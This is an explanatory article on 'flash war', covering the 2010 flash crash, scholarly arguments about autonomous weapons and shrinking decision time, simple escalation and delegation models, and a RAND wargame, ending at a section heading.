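# Flash war and shrinking decision time: the evidence on military automation since 2019

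## What a flash war is and where the idea came from

A flash war is a conflict that automated military systems start or escalate faster than people can understand or stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other. Writers on military technology then asked whether weapons, sensors and planning software on two hostile sides could escalate a border incident in a similar way.

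The fear behind the phrase "flash war" is about the speed of escalation, meaning an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In arguments about flash war, people often confuse this with the speed at which a military finds and strikes targets. An army could halve the time it needs to hit a tank without changing how quickly a crisis turns into a war.

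### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began with an ordinary transaction, in which a large mutual fund company set out to sell E-mini futures to protect itself against falling share prices. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trade only electronically, on an exchange in Chicago. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote its timeline at length in *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records.

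At 2:32 p.m. New York time the company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, at first bought much of what it sold. So did arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began selling too. Because the program's pace depended on volume, their rapid trading made it sell faster.

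By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had dropped 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of that morning's level. At that second a safeguard in the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares moved much further. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of 2:40. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the best-known index of American shares, was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below its opening level (accounts of the day often say nearly 10 percent). Most of the fall came within minutes, and by 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

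CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, rejected the official account at once. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the fall was steepest. It also said that more than half of the selling took place while the market was rising again. This fits the official figures, since if the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The two sides seem to agree on most of the numbers, but the regulators' staffs saw selling without regard to price, while CME Group saw an order that adapted to the market's liquidity. CME Group was not a neutral party, since the fall began on its exchange. Its figure for the steepest minutes also doesn't rule out the seller as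 a cause, because the seller's earlier sales could have already used up the willing buyers.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported that some in the business were not convinced by the official account. The press named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, though the regulators' staffs did not. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. Kirilenko and his colleagues, who had records showing the account behind each trade, concluded in their 2014 revision that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. High-frequency trading software routinely takes the last few contracts available at the best price, just ahead of slower traders. In a calm market this moves the price slightly sooner than it would have moved anyway, but in a falling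 market with few buyers it speeds the fall. An early draft of Kirilenko's study had supplied part of the official account, so the two are not independent.

In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using high-frequency algorithms to manipulate the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement said he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance that helped bring on the crash. Scharre (2016) concluded in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that several causes had probably combined, and that automated trading had at least deepened the fall. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim. A person decided to sell in a market already nervous about events in Europe, and trading software then helped turn the sale into a collapse.

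### From the stock market to the battlefield

Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dealt with autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. He judged the danger of any automatic system by the harm its task can do when it goes wrong and by how long it runs before a person can correct it. That delay depends on the form of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the system, but needs time to notice the fault and work out what to do. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in soon enough.

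Scharre saw the flash crash as a case of supervision that came too late. He thought the military version would be harder to manage because enemies hide their software from each other, so nobody can test in advance how two hostile systems will interact. An opponent may also be able to manipulate a system whose behaviour it can predict. After 2010 American regulators added more circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when a price moves too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre wrote that war has no referee to call "time out", so militaries must build their own safeguards. He stressed the danger of mass fratricide most, in which a faulty or hacked weapon keeps firing at its own side until it runs out of ammunition. Unintended escalation in a crisis was also a possible result.

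In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer describe how autonomous weapons could escalate a severe crisis in which both sides think war may break out. Each side has deployed swarms of autonomous drones close to the other's. The controlling software has a split second to react to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an abrupt manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could then set off a counter-attack, to which the other side's software would respond. The two sides cannot rehearse this together, so neither can know beforehand how such an exchange would unfold.

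Altmann and Sauer contrasted this with the Cold War, when ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. People used that time to recheck false alarms, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. They also gave a civilian example that unfolded more slowly than the flash crash. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million over several weeks, until one of the sellers noticed.

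They acknowledge that the mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides. They also slightly misdescribe how the 2010 flash crash was stopped, crediting circuit breakers set up by the authorities. The exchange's own trading pause stopped the fall in futures. It worked because every order for that contract passed through one company's computers, and two opposing armies have no shared system like that.

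Altmann and Sauer did not use the phrase "flash war", but it was in use by then. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research used it in 2017 to describe the shrinking time between decision and action. Scharre brought it to a wider public in September 2018 with *A Million Mistakes a Second*, an essay in Foreign Policy. He pointed out that stock markets have circuit breakers and battlefields do not, and mentioned Chinese military academics who foresaw a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. His book *Army of None*, also from 2018, made the same comparison with the stock market at greater length.

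Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley, wrote the most detailed early description of such a war, a short piece of fiction in the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*. In their story, China and the United States have both fielded software that fuses intelligence and recommends what to do. Neither side lets its system authorise lethal force, but China, seeking an advantage, has connected its system directly to non-lethal functions (logistics, cyber operations, satellites, power supply), whose readiness rises automatically when the software recommends it.

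In a hypothetical scenario, a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides in the South China Sea with a Chinese ship carrying secret equipment at 4:35 a.m. on 17 May 2024, and the Chinese ship sinks. At 4:47 the American system reports that Chinese logistics and cyber forces are becoming more active, and soon infers a possible lightning strike. At 5:05 the Chinese system detects heavier American communications. At 5:15 American leaders order a show of force, as their system recommends. Five minutes later Chinese leaders, expecting an imminent attack, approve a pre-emptive strike that their system has already planned. Seven seconds later the American system warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24 the fighting is over and millions are dead.

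The story relies on many coincidences and is not evidence that such a war is likely. It is interesting because a person approves every lethal step. The three officers thought the debate had focused too much on whether a human pulls the trigger and too little on what that human knows. They compared the leaders to drivers who follow a map app because it is usually right, without knowing how it chose the route. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

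### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019

In February 2019 the website Lawfare published *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed a centre on AI governance at Oxford. They do not use the phrase "flash war" or mention the crash of 2010.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI risk more broadly. They argued that discussions of it tended to sort harms into misuse, where somebody uses a system badly, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their essay adds structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives everyone faces, even without misuse or malfunction. They introduce speed with the example of the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced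 governments in 1914 to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once, and so helped cause a war that few of them wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Their main example of what AI might do is nuclear. Deterrence rests on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to collect and process data on an opponent's missiles, submarines and command systems, a state might fear that a first strike could destroy all of its own. Even a defensively minded government would then feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis. This would undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war even if the war involved no autonomous weapons. They wrote that the plausibility of this scenario "remains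 to be seen". They also briefly applied the reasoning to cyber operations, where AI that favours attackers could increase the pressure to break into an opponent's networks early and to escalate quickly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss machines acting at speed only towards the end, when they quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and it found itself at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Machine speed means a pace too fast for a person to approve each step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the remark to argue that competition can make a government feel unable to do without a system it knows is accident-prone. They find the same pressure in civilian life. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent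 the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors.

The essay supports the view that competition can push states towards fast and risky systems, and that technology can create pressure to strike early. It does not describe two automated forces setting each other off. A 2019 baseline for flash war should therefore take that cascade from Scharre and from Altmann and Sauer.

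Later writing on catastrophic AI risk tended to merge the two ideas. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats automated warfare as part of an AI race in which competition pushes militaries to hand over control, and accidents can then escalate before anyone can intervene. The merged argument is more alarming than either original, but harder to test because it joins several claims that could be true or false separately.

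### Three claims under one name

It helps to pull them apart and give them letters.

- Claim A: machines react to machines in a cascade. Two automated systems, each working as designed or suffering some small fault, answer each other's moves until a minor event has become a major one.
- Claim B: people still decide, but with too little time. Their decision time, meaning the time a person has to judge a situation before a response is sent or becomes useless, shrinks until their approval is close to a formality.
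- Claim C: competition pushes states to hand decisions to machines. Each government would prefer to keep people in charge but fears an opponent that doesn't.

The drone swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe are a pure case of claim A, which can come true only if both sides have authorized machines to act on their own. They can do this through autonomous weapons or other forms of pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders or machines advance authority to use force. Claim B doesn't require machines to have this authority. A general with four minutes to respond to a software-generated summary is an example of claim B, even if every weapon on both sides has a human operator.

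Claim C concerns what governments choose before any crisis begins. It could be correct even if a flash war never happened, for instance because the automated systems were reliable or the states that owned them never fought each other. In 2016, while still in office, Work described the pressure to delegate. He told an interviewer, in a passage that Altmann and Sauer quote, that the United States would not delegate lethal authority except in things faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete.

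The *PRISM* story illustrates all three claims. Competition leads the Americans to field their system in January 2024, before they finish testing it. China's automated preparations set off an American alarm, a small cascade between machines. People then make every lethal decision, within minutes and on the advice of software they don't understand. A rule that a person must approve each shot would block the cascade that Altmann and Sauer feared, but it would have changed nothing in this story because both governments already followed such a rule. So evidence for one claim cannot simply be counted as evidence for the others.

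### Terms, and five things to measure

A targeting-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. It is not an autonomous weapon, although the difference may be small if people approve its output without checking it. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side was not foreseen. In the *PRISM* story, for example, American leaders meant to deter China with a show of force but frightened it into attacking. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken launch. An example would be a drone swarm that mistakes sunlight for a rocket and opens fire.

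Talk of a growing risk needs something to count. Five quantities would bear on it, and none of them is enough alone.

1. Sensor-to-shooter time is the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It is the easiest of the five to find, partly because armed forces and manufacturers like to advertise it. It measures how fast a military strikes and not how fast a conflict grows, so a fall in it matters to flash war only if it leads an opponent to act sooner or with less thought.

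2. Human time per approval is how long a person spends on a proposed target before agreeing to it. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of claim B on the battlefield. Averages can mislead here, since a few careful reviews may hide many hasty ones. The figure also reveals nothing about how long a president or a theatre commander would have in a crisis.

3. The share of engagements without human target selection bears on claim A, and it depends heavily on what one counts. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode in which it fires at whatever it detects as a target, friendly or hostile. The Mk 48 torpedo, once a crew has launched it and set its search limits, will home in on any other vessel it finds inside them. Price and his colleagues described both as accepted parts of the arsenal in 2018. If such weapons count, the share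 was above zero well before 2019, and the useful question is whether it has spread from short-range defence to attack.

4. The time between escalatory steps in a crisis comes nearest to the idea itself. In the *PRISM* story five minutes separate the American show of force from China's decision to strike. Real crises are few, analysts must agree on what counts as a step, and governments move quickly or slowly for political reasons that have little to do with software. A shorter interval in one crisis would be weak evidence. A run of shorter intervals between states that had automated more of their forces would be worth much more.

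5. The number of unintended engagements that led to escalation would be the most telling figure. An unintended engagement is an attack on something the operators did not mean to attack, such as the friendly aircraft that American Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003. Such incidents happen without widening a war, and the ones that do not escalate matter as much to the estimate as the ones that do. Militaries also have good reasons to keep both kinds quiet, so a low count may reflect secrecy as easily as safety.

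## Theoretical arguments about speed and escalation

Most of the case for expecting a flash war is theoretical because there is little empirical evidence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so it is too early to assess the effect empirically. He finds logical arguments on both sides and no data to decide between them. Until there is such data, readers can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises and which premises are doubtful.

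### Systems with no slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex technologies sometimes fail because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. How far a failure spreads depends on what he called tight coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which each action directly causes the next and people have little time, visibility or opportunity to intervene.

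Applied to war, the argument is that military software is so complex that it is bound to fail occasionally in ways its designers did not expect. Automation couples the parts of a force more tightly and shortens the time between steps, so a small failure will sometimes become a large one before anyone can stop it.

The premise about failures is hard to dispute. The F-35 fighter depends on more than 20 million lines of code, and nobody knows how to remove every error from a program that size. In 2007 a software fault disabled the navigation, fuel subsystems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Copies of the same program can all fail at once in this way, whereas eight pilots would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

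The argument that failure leads to escalation is weaker. The F-22 fault hurt only the side that owned the aircraft. A failure widens a conflict only if an opponent takes its effects for an attack and responds. Perrow's theory describes a single system. Two rival forces may each have no slack internally, while distance, doubt and cautious leaders leave plenty of it between them. Horowitz adds that views of the risk depend on how people read the Cold War. Those who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will find any added complexity dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will think the risk manageable.

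### Secret rules on both sides

Scharre's point that enemies cannot test their software against each other connects the two forces. The same problem arose in the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) recounts his reasons. The software would have had to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. Militaries normally repair software in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

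Parnas was writing about a defence against missiles, which do not learn or adapt much in flight. Two automated forces facing each other would be harder to predict, since each would face an opponent it had not been tested against. They might also follow quite different rules. According to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite, American officials worry most about false alarms from warning systems, while Chinese officials worry more about missed attacks. An American designer would be wrong to assume that Chinese software was as slow to raise the alarm as American software. A third country could also hack one side's system and use it to widen a limited war.

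All this shows that the result would be hard to predict, but not that it would be escalation. Two systems might just as well ignore each other, or one might stop working. A military cascade needs feedback like that of the flash crash, with activity on one side triggering greater activity on the other.

### Fear of losing quickly

Fast automated systems could also cause escalation without malfunctioning. Horowitz made a version of this argument in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, and developed it the same year with Scharre and Velez-Green. Leaders who expect an automated opponent to defeat their conventional forces before they can reach a reasoned decision may fear losing their command systems, or their hold on power, without a chance to respond. They could try to avoid this by putting nuclear forces on higher alert, automating more of the launch process, pre-delegating authority to field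 commanders, or planning to strike first. All of these make it easier for a crisis to turn into a war that nobody wanted.

Suppose leaders are deciding whether to strike first. Let p be the probability that the other side is about to attack, L the extra loss from being hit first, and W the loss from starting a war that would otherwise not have happened. Striking first looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means p must exceed W/(L + W). If L and W are equal, leaders would need to think an attack more likely than not. If L is four times W, a probability above 20 percent is enough. If L is a quarter of W, they would need more than 80 percent. A faster opponent raises L, which lowers this threshold. With less time to decide, leaders are also less likely to discover a false alarm and lower their estimate of p before acting.

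The most obvious objection to this argument is that L may be small, because a state whose submarines and mobile missiles will survive a first strike loses little by waiting. Horowitz points out that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. The main exception is a state that runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, because an attack on the conventional side could also damage the nuclear side.

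Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the danger of AI exposing a state's missiles and submarines, but Horowitz and colleagues think people overrate it. To disarm an enemy, an attacker has to find and track every launcher, pass the data to weapons in time and hit all the launchers nearly at once, while the enemy jams sensors and sets out decoys. Small underwater drones have short range and limited power, and radio works badly under water. One surviving warhead could destroy a city. Horowitz and colleagues concede, though, that a government that merely believes its arsenal is vulnerable may still raise its alert level or delegate authority to launch.

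Pre-delegation can also reduce the pressure to launch quickly. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how automated it was and whether it was ever fully in service. Once activated in a crisis, it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check for contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and no contact, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former officers said it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would not have to "use or lose" their weapons on ambiguous warning. In the terms above, Perimeter lowered L, but it also created a new way for a sensor fault to lead to a launch.

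### The delegation race as a game

The claim that competition pushes states to hand decisions to machines can be written as a game. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people deciding or to delegate to machines. Four quantities matter:

- a is what a state gains by being the only one to delegate.
- b is what a state loses by being the only one that doesn't.
- c is the cost of delegating to the state that does it, in accidents and lost control.
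- e is the further harm to each state when both delegate, because two fast forces may set each other off.

When both delegate, neither has a speed advantage. With invented values of a = 2, b = 3, c = 1 and e = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

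Whatever B does, A does better by delegating. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B does not delegate, and −2 instead of −3 if B does. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both delegate and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither delegated. Horowitz and colleagues make the same point without numbers in a footnote, where they write that automation that speeds up a response may help when one side has it and do harm when both do.

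The result depends on two conditions. A state gains by delegating against a restrained rival only if a is greater than c, and against a rival that has delegated only if b is greater than c + e. If a falls to 0.5, a lone delegator ends at −0.5 and has no reason to move first, though it would still delegate if it expected its rival to. The problem is then one of trust, which reliable inspection could solve. If instead unreliable machines raise c to 2.5, neither state delegates.

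There are reasons to think autonomy gives a large advantage in some kinds of combat. Altmann and Sauer note that a drone without a radio link avoids the delay between an operator's command and the aircraft's response, and cannot be cut off by jamming. Inspection would be difficult because a weapon's autonomy depends on software that nobody can see from outside, and because an ordinary remotely controlled drone can be converted to operate autonomously. Automated retaliation makes a poor threat for a similar reason, since a state would struggle to prove to its enemy that it had automated.

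In practice, governments can choose between people and machines separately for each task. They can automate a ship's defence against missiles while keeping people in charge of attacks on another country's territory, and the four quantities will differ for each task. The game is therefore a better guide to which tasks a military will delegate first than to whether it will delegate in general.

### A worked example of a cascade

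This hypothetical example is meant only to show which quantities matter. Two forces exchange fire in turn, and each reply is k times the size of the shot before it. A reply takes a decision time d plus a weapon flight time f. People need a time T to understand what is happening and intervene. In that time, the forces complete T/(d + f) replies, rounded down, and the final reply is k raised to that number times the size of the first shot.

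If k = 1.1 and T = 30 minutes, each side answers with 10 percent more than it received, and the exchange lasts half an hour. If people take ten minutes over each reply and the weapons arrive at once, there is time for three replies, and the exchange grows by a third. If machines take ten seconds, there is time for 180, and the last would be about 28 million times the size of the opening shot. No arsenal is that large, so the supply of weapons would limit the exchange. A force with a stock 10,000 times the size of the opening shot would run short by the 97th reply, after about 16 minutes. Adding flight time would change these results greatly.

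| Flight time | Replies, ten-minute human decisions | Growth | Replies, ten-second machine decisions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.33 times | 180 | 28 million times |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 1.21 times | 45 | 73 times |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 1.21 times | 13 | 3.5 times |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1.1 times | 2 | 1.21 times |

When weapons take ten minutes to arrive, replacing people with machines adds one reply to the exchange. The danger of a runaway exchange therefore lies mainly where weapons arrive almost at once, as in cyber operations, electronic warfare and short-range combat between drones or ships. Work's two exceptions, cyber and electronic warfare, both fall in this group. Cyber operations may not escalate steadily, however, because attackers cannot simply make an intrusion 10 percent larger. Horowitz and colleagues worry about escalation in a single step, in which an autonomous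 cyber tool strays into an opponent's strategic military networks during a crisis.

Escalation also depends on k, the size of each reply relative to the last. If each reply is 10 percent smaller than the one before, the exchange dies out, and machines only finish it sooner. The shots then total at most ten times the first one. The value of k comes from the rules people write and from what they think will deter an opponent, and nothing about automation makes it larger than 1.

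The table's one serious flaw is that it assumes each side waits for the other's weapons to land. Under a launch-on-warning posture, a force fires when it detects a launch, so flight time does not slow it, and software could order several rounds while the first missiles were still in the air. The ten-minute row is reassuring only for states prepared to absorb a strike before responding. Flight time is also of limited use if nobody can recall a weapon. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, and Horowitz and colleagues observe that if Moscow could not recall it, peace talks would take place with a nuclear strike already on its way.

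### Why militaries may hold back

Horowitz counters that many of the frightening scenarios assume states will act against their own obvious interests. Leaders dislike tying their hands in a crisis. Officers want control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and want them to work. A system with serious safety flaws is by definition a bad system, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. People are also an imperfect safeguard, since tired, angry or badly trained soldiers make fatal mistakes that software might avoid.

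Faster machines can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, staff need 10 to detect and confirm it, and carrying out an order takes 5. The leader then has 15 minutes to think, or 23 if software cuts detection and confirmation to 2. Horowitz suggests that a leader under less time pressure is more likely to reason carefully than to go by first impressions. Automation can speed up carrying out an order too. Both the United States and Russia have reportedly been able to retarget their missiles within 10 seconds, which makes it easier to leave them aimed at nothing in peacetime.

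I find this persuasive on one condition, namely that the minutes saved actually go to the leader.

A commander could use the time that automation saves to fire sooner rather than to deliberate, and an opponent with faster missiles could eliminate the saving. Speed also does not correct bad information. There is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so designers would have to use simulated ones. In the late Cold War, the KGB ran a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to show when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. Its officers tended to report what the leadership already believed, and the program's results then deepened the leadership's fears.

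Lindsay has a different objection. He argues that today's AI makes predictions, which are useful only when there is good data and people agree on what they want. Commercial firms operate under laws, standards and stable habits that supply both. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the people fighting them disagree about their aims. Machine learning also works best on things that do not change quickly, so a faster war would undermine the systems meant to speed it up. He concludes that armies that adopt AI will need more people to supply data, repair software and settle disputes over what it should do.

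If he is right, decisions to widen a war are among the hardest things to automate, while logistics and administration are among the easiest. He expects enemies to avoid fights in which machines excel and instead attack civilians or open new fronts, which would make wars longer. Later progress in AI could weaken his point about common sense more easily than his point about data, because there will never be thousands of great-power wars to learn from.

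This is only partly reassuring. Armed forces sometimes buy systems that do not work. Parnas recalled people who knew that nobody could build the missile-defence software but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. If realistic testing is impossible before a war, armed forces' desire for working systems will not reliably keep bad ones out. Automating routine military work is not always harmless either. In the *PRISM* story, automated logistics and cyber preparations set off the American alarm.

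A 2018 report by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, also found that common fears about autonomous weapons do not match how armed forces use weapons. This gives some reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios, but the report describes practice before the war in Ukraine and cannot show how practice would change under pressure from a faster enemy.

### How secure a state feels

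Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides by asking which states would take the risks. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, the less it gains from fast but unreliable AI in its nuclear forces. This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for such uses, while Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be similarly tempted. He thinks autocrats may also be more willing to take the risk, because automation leaves fewer people who could disobey an order.

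Horowitz describes three periods in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally as much as its performance warrants. He places the greatest danger in the first period. By his account, the same system could be hazardous in one decade and useful in another.

In the delegation game, a secure arsenal makes b small, so a state loses little by being slower and has little reason to delegate. The argument fits nuclear forces well but conventional forces much less well, since a government that feels safe from nuclear attack may feel freer to experiment with autonomous drones at sea or in the air. Leaders can also lose confidence in their arsenal if they come to believe that AI can find their submarines. The claim will be hard to test because only nine states have nuclear weapons and they keep the relevant programmes secret. Horowitz himself calls it an empirical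 question that the coming years will help to answer.

### People in the loop and military circuit breakers

A person in the loop can end a cascade only by refusing to reply or by replying with less. Delay alone gives others time to act but does not end the exchange. In the worked example, requiring approval for each reply lengthens d but does not change k. Ten minutes of thought per reply cuts 180 replies to three. Twenty seconds, enough to read a recommendation and press a button, still allows 90, and the last would be about 5,300 times as large as the first.

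People with only a single warning to go on have both rejected it and trusted it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with the highest confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds that the warning was real were about even and reported a malfunction. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews also had the final decision, but they trusted the system and shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is not a complete safeguard, because people who rely on automation can lose the skill and understanding they would need to overrule it. A frightened person can also respond with more force than the software would have.

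A circuit breaker instead limits T, the length of the exchange. If a device halted the exchange after one minute, machines that reply every ten seconds would complete six replies, and the last would be 1.8 times the size of the first. Between enemies, a mutual pause would require both sides to agree beforehand on what counts as too fast, detect it at about the same time, and verify that the other had stopped. The signal would also have to survive jamming and be impossible for either side to fake, or an attacker could trigger the pause and strike during it. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to convince an opponent that an incident involving software was an accident.

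One side acting alone can keep an exchange from escalating. Suppose that A always answers with 10 percent more than it received, and B's software has a cap that makes it answer with 10 percent less. Each pair of replies then multiplies the violence by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and the exchange slowly shrinks even though A has no cap. Limits on ammunition, area or rate of fire would have a similar effect. B has to accept in advance that it will take more fire than it returns in every round. A government that expects to lose the war within the hour is unlikely to set such a limit.

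## Wargames and experiments with people

Researchers can study whether people would answer an attack with more or less force by putting them into invented crises, mostly through wargames and survey experiments. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders and make decisions as a scenario unfolds, while rules or umpires determine the results. In a survey experiment, each participant reads a short scenario and answers questions, and the researchers randomly vary a detail to see whether the answers change. Wargames show more about why people act as they do, while survey experiments make it easier to tell what caused a difference.

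### A game that escalated

The study closest to the idea of a flash war is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong's team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

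In December 2020, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of a wargame. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and it failed.

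China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory and the game ended, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

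Wong's team concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. This is the most direct support for claim A, the cascade between machines, from any study with human players discussed here. However, the moves in the game only partly fit that conclusion. The turning points were a blockade that nobody understood, attacks on uncrewed targets that must have seemed low-stakes, and a deliberate decision to sink a crewed submarine. The foundation's analysis attributes the escalation to the machines' obscure reasoning and the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed targets, neither of which requires speed.

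In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. The first human deaths in the game ruled that out, and she called it "a different game after that".

The team also compared forces by whether people or machines made the decisions and whether people or machines were on the battlefield. They judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can hold back and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. They judged it most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but the allies spent most of the game reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. If real wars worked this way, commanders would have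 a reason to delegate more, as claim C predicts. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, a reason to delegate that has little to do with winning a fight.

One game can show that a path to war is possible, but not how common it is. Wong's team also ran no comparison game in which the same players had slower forces. A crisis that opens with China announcing that it will impose its will on the region might well end in a missile attack without any AI. The autonomous systems existed only on paper, so their behaviour reflected what people in 2020 or earlier thought such machines would do. The team called its report exploratory and recommended more games.

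### Losing a drone or losing a crew

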